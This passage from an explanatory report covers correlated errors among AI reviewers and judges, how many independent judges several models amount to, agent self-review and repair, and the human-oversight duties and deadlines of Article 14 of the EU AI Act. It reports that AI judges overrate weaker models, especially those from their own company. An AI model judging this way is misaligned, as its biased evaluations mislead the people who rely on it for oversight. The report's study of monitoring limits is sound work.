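Adding a second reviewer helps in every row, but choosing one from a different model family gains less than one percentage point more, and a more accurate reviewer from the same family helps more than that. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another type of classifier the order reversed, with 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Judging claims is a simpler task than reviewing another model's work, where they think errors may overlap more.

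Other measurements show a larger family effect. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 between AI judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. A common formula treats n judges with correlation ρ as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. By this formula, two judges from the same family are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges, and two from different families to about 1.5. Adding more judges gains little. The nine in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item in the whole test. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5, and changing the model family or the style of the instructions did not remove the shared errors.

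*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, and models used as judges tended to overrate weaker models, especially their own company's. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

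The rest comes from the tasks. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten agents from four companies, and on the first attempt all ten failed to complete the same 16% of the chains. Some requests are hard for any agent, just as some tumours are hard for both radiologists and AI to detect.

Song tested models from different companies as reviewers of 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus 4.6. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from adding a better reviewer rather than from using different models. Because the errors were planted, the experiment cannot show whether a model overlooks the kinds of mistake it makes itself.

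An organisation should therefore choose its reviewer for accuracy first and, when two are about equally accurate, prefer the one from a different model family than the agent. Checks that do not depend on a model's opinion are better still. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, agents asked to review finished code were right only 53% of the time. When agents instead learned that their work had failed a hidden test and had one chance to repair it, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. However, the repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a step broke something that had worked before.

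### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the risk of automation bias, or relying too much on the output. Awareness may not be enough, because in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists usually followed wrong suggestions.

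The article requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must verify critical decisions. Some law enforcement and border control uses are exempt. This two-person check is double reading, and Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that it works better if the second person cannot see the first one's answer.

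These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, Data Protection Report (2026) gives 2 August 2028, which would presumably apply to software that reads mammograms. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as a stand-alone high-risk system, but one that only writes ordinary software would probably fall outside both groups.
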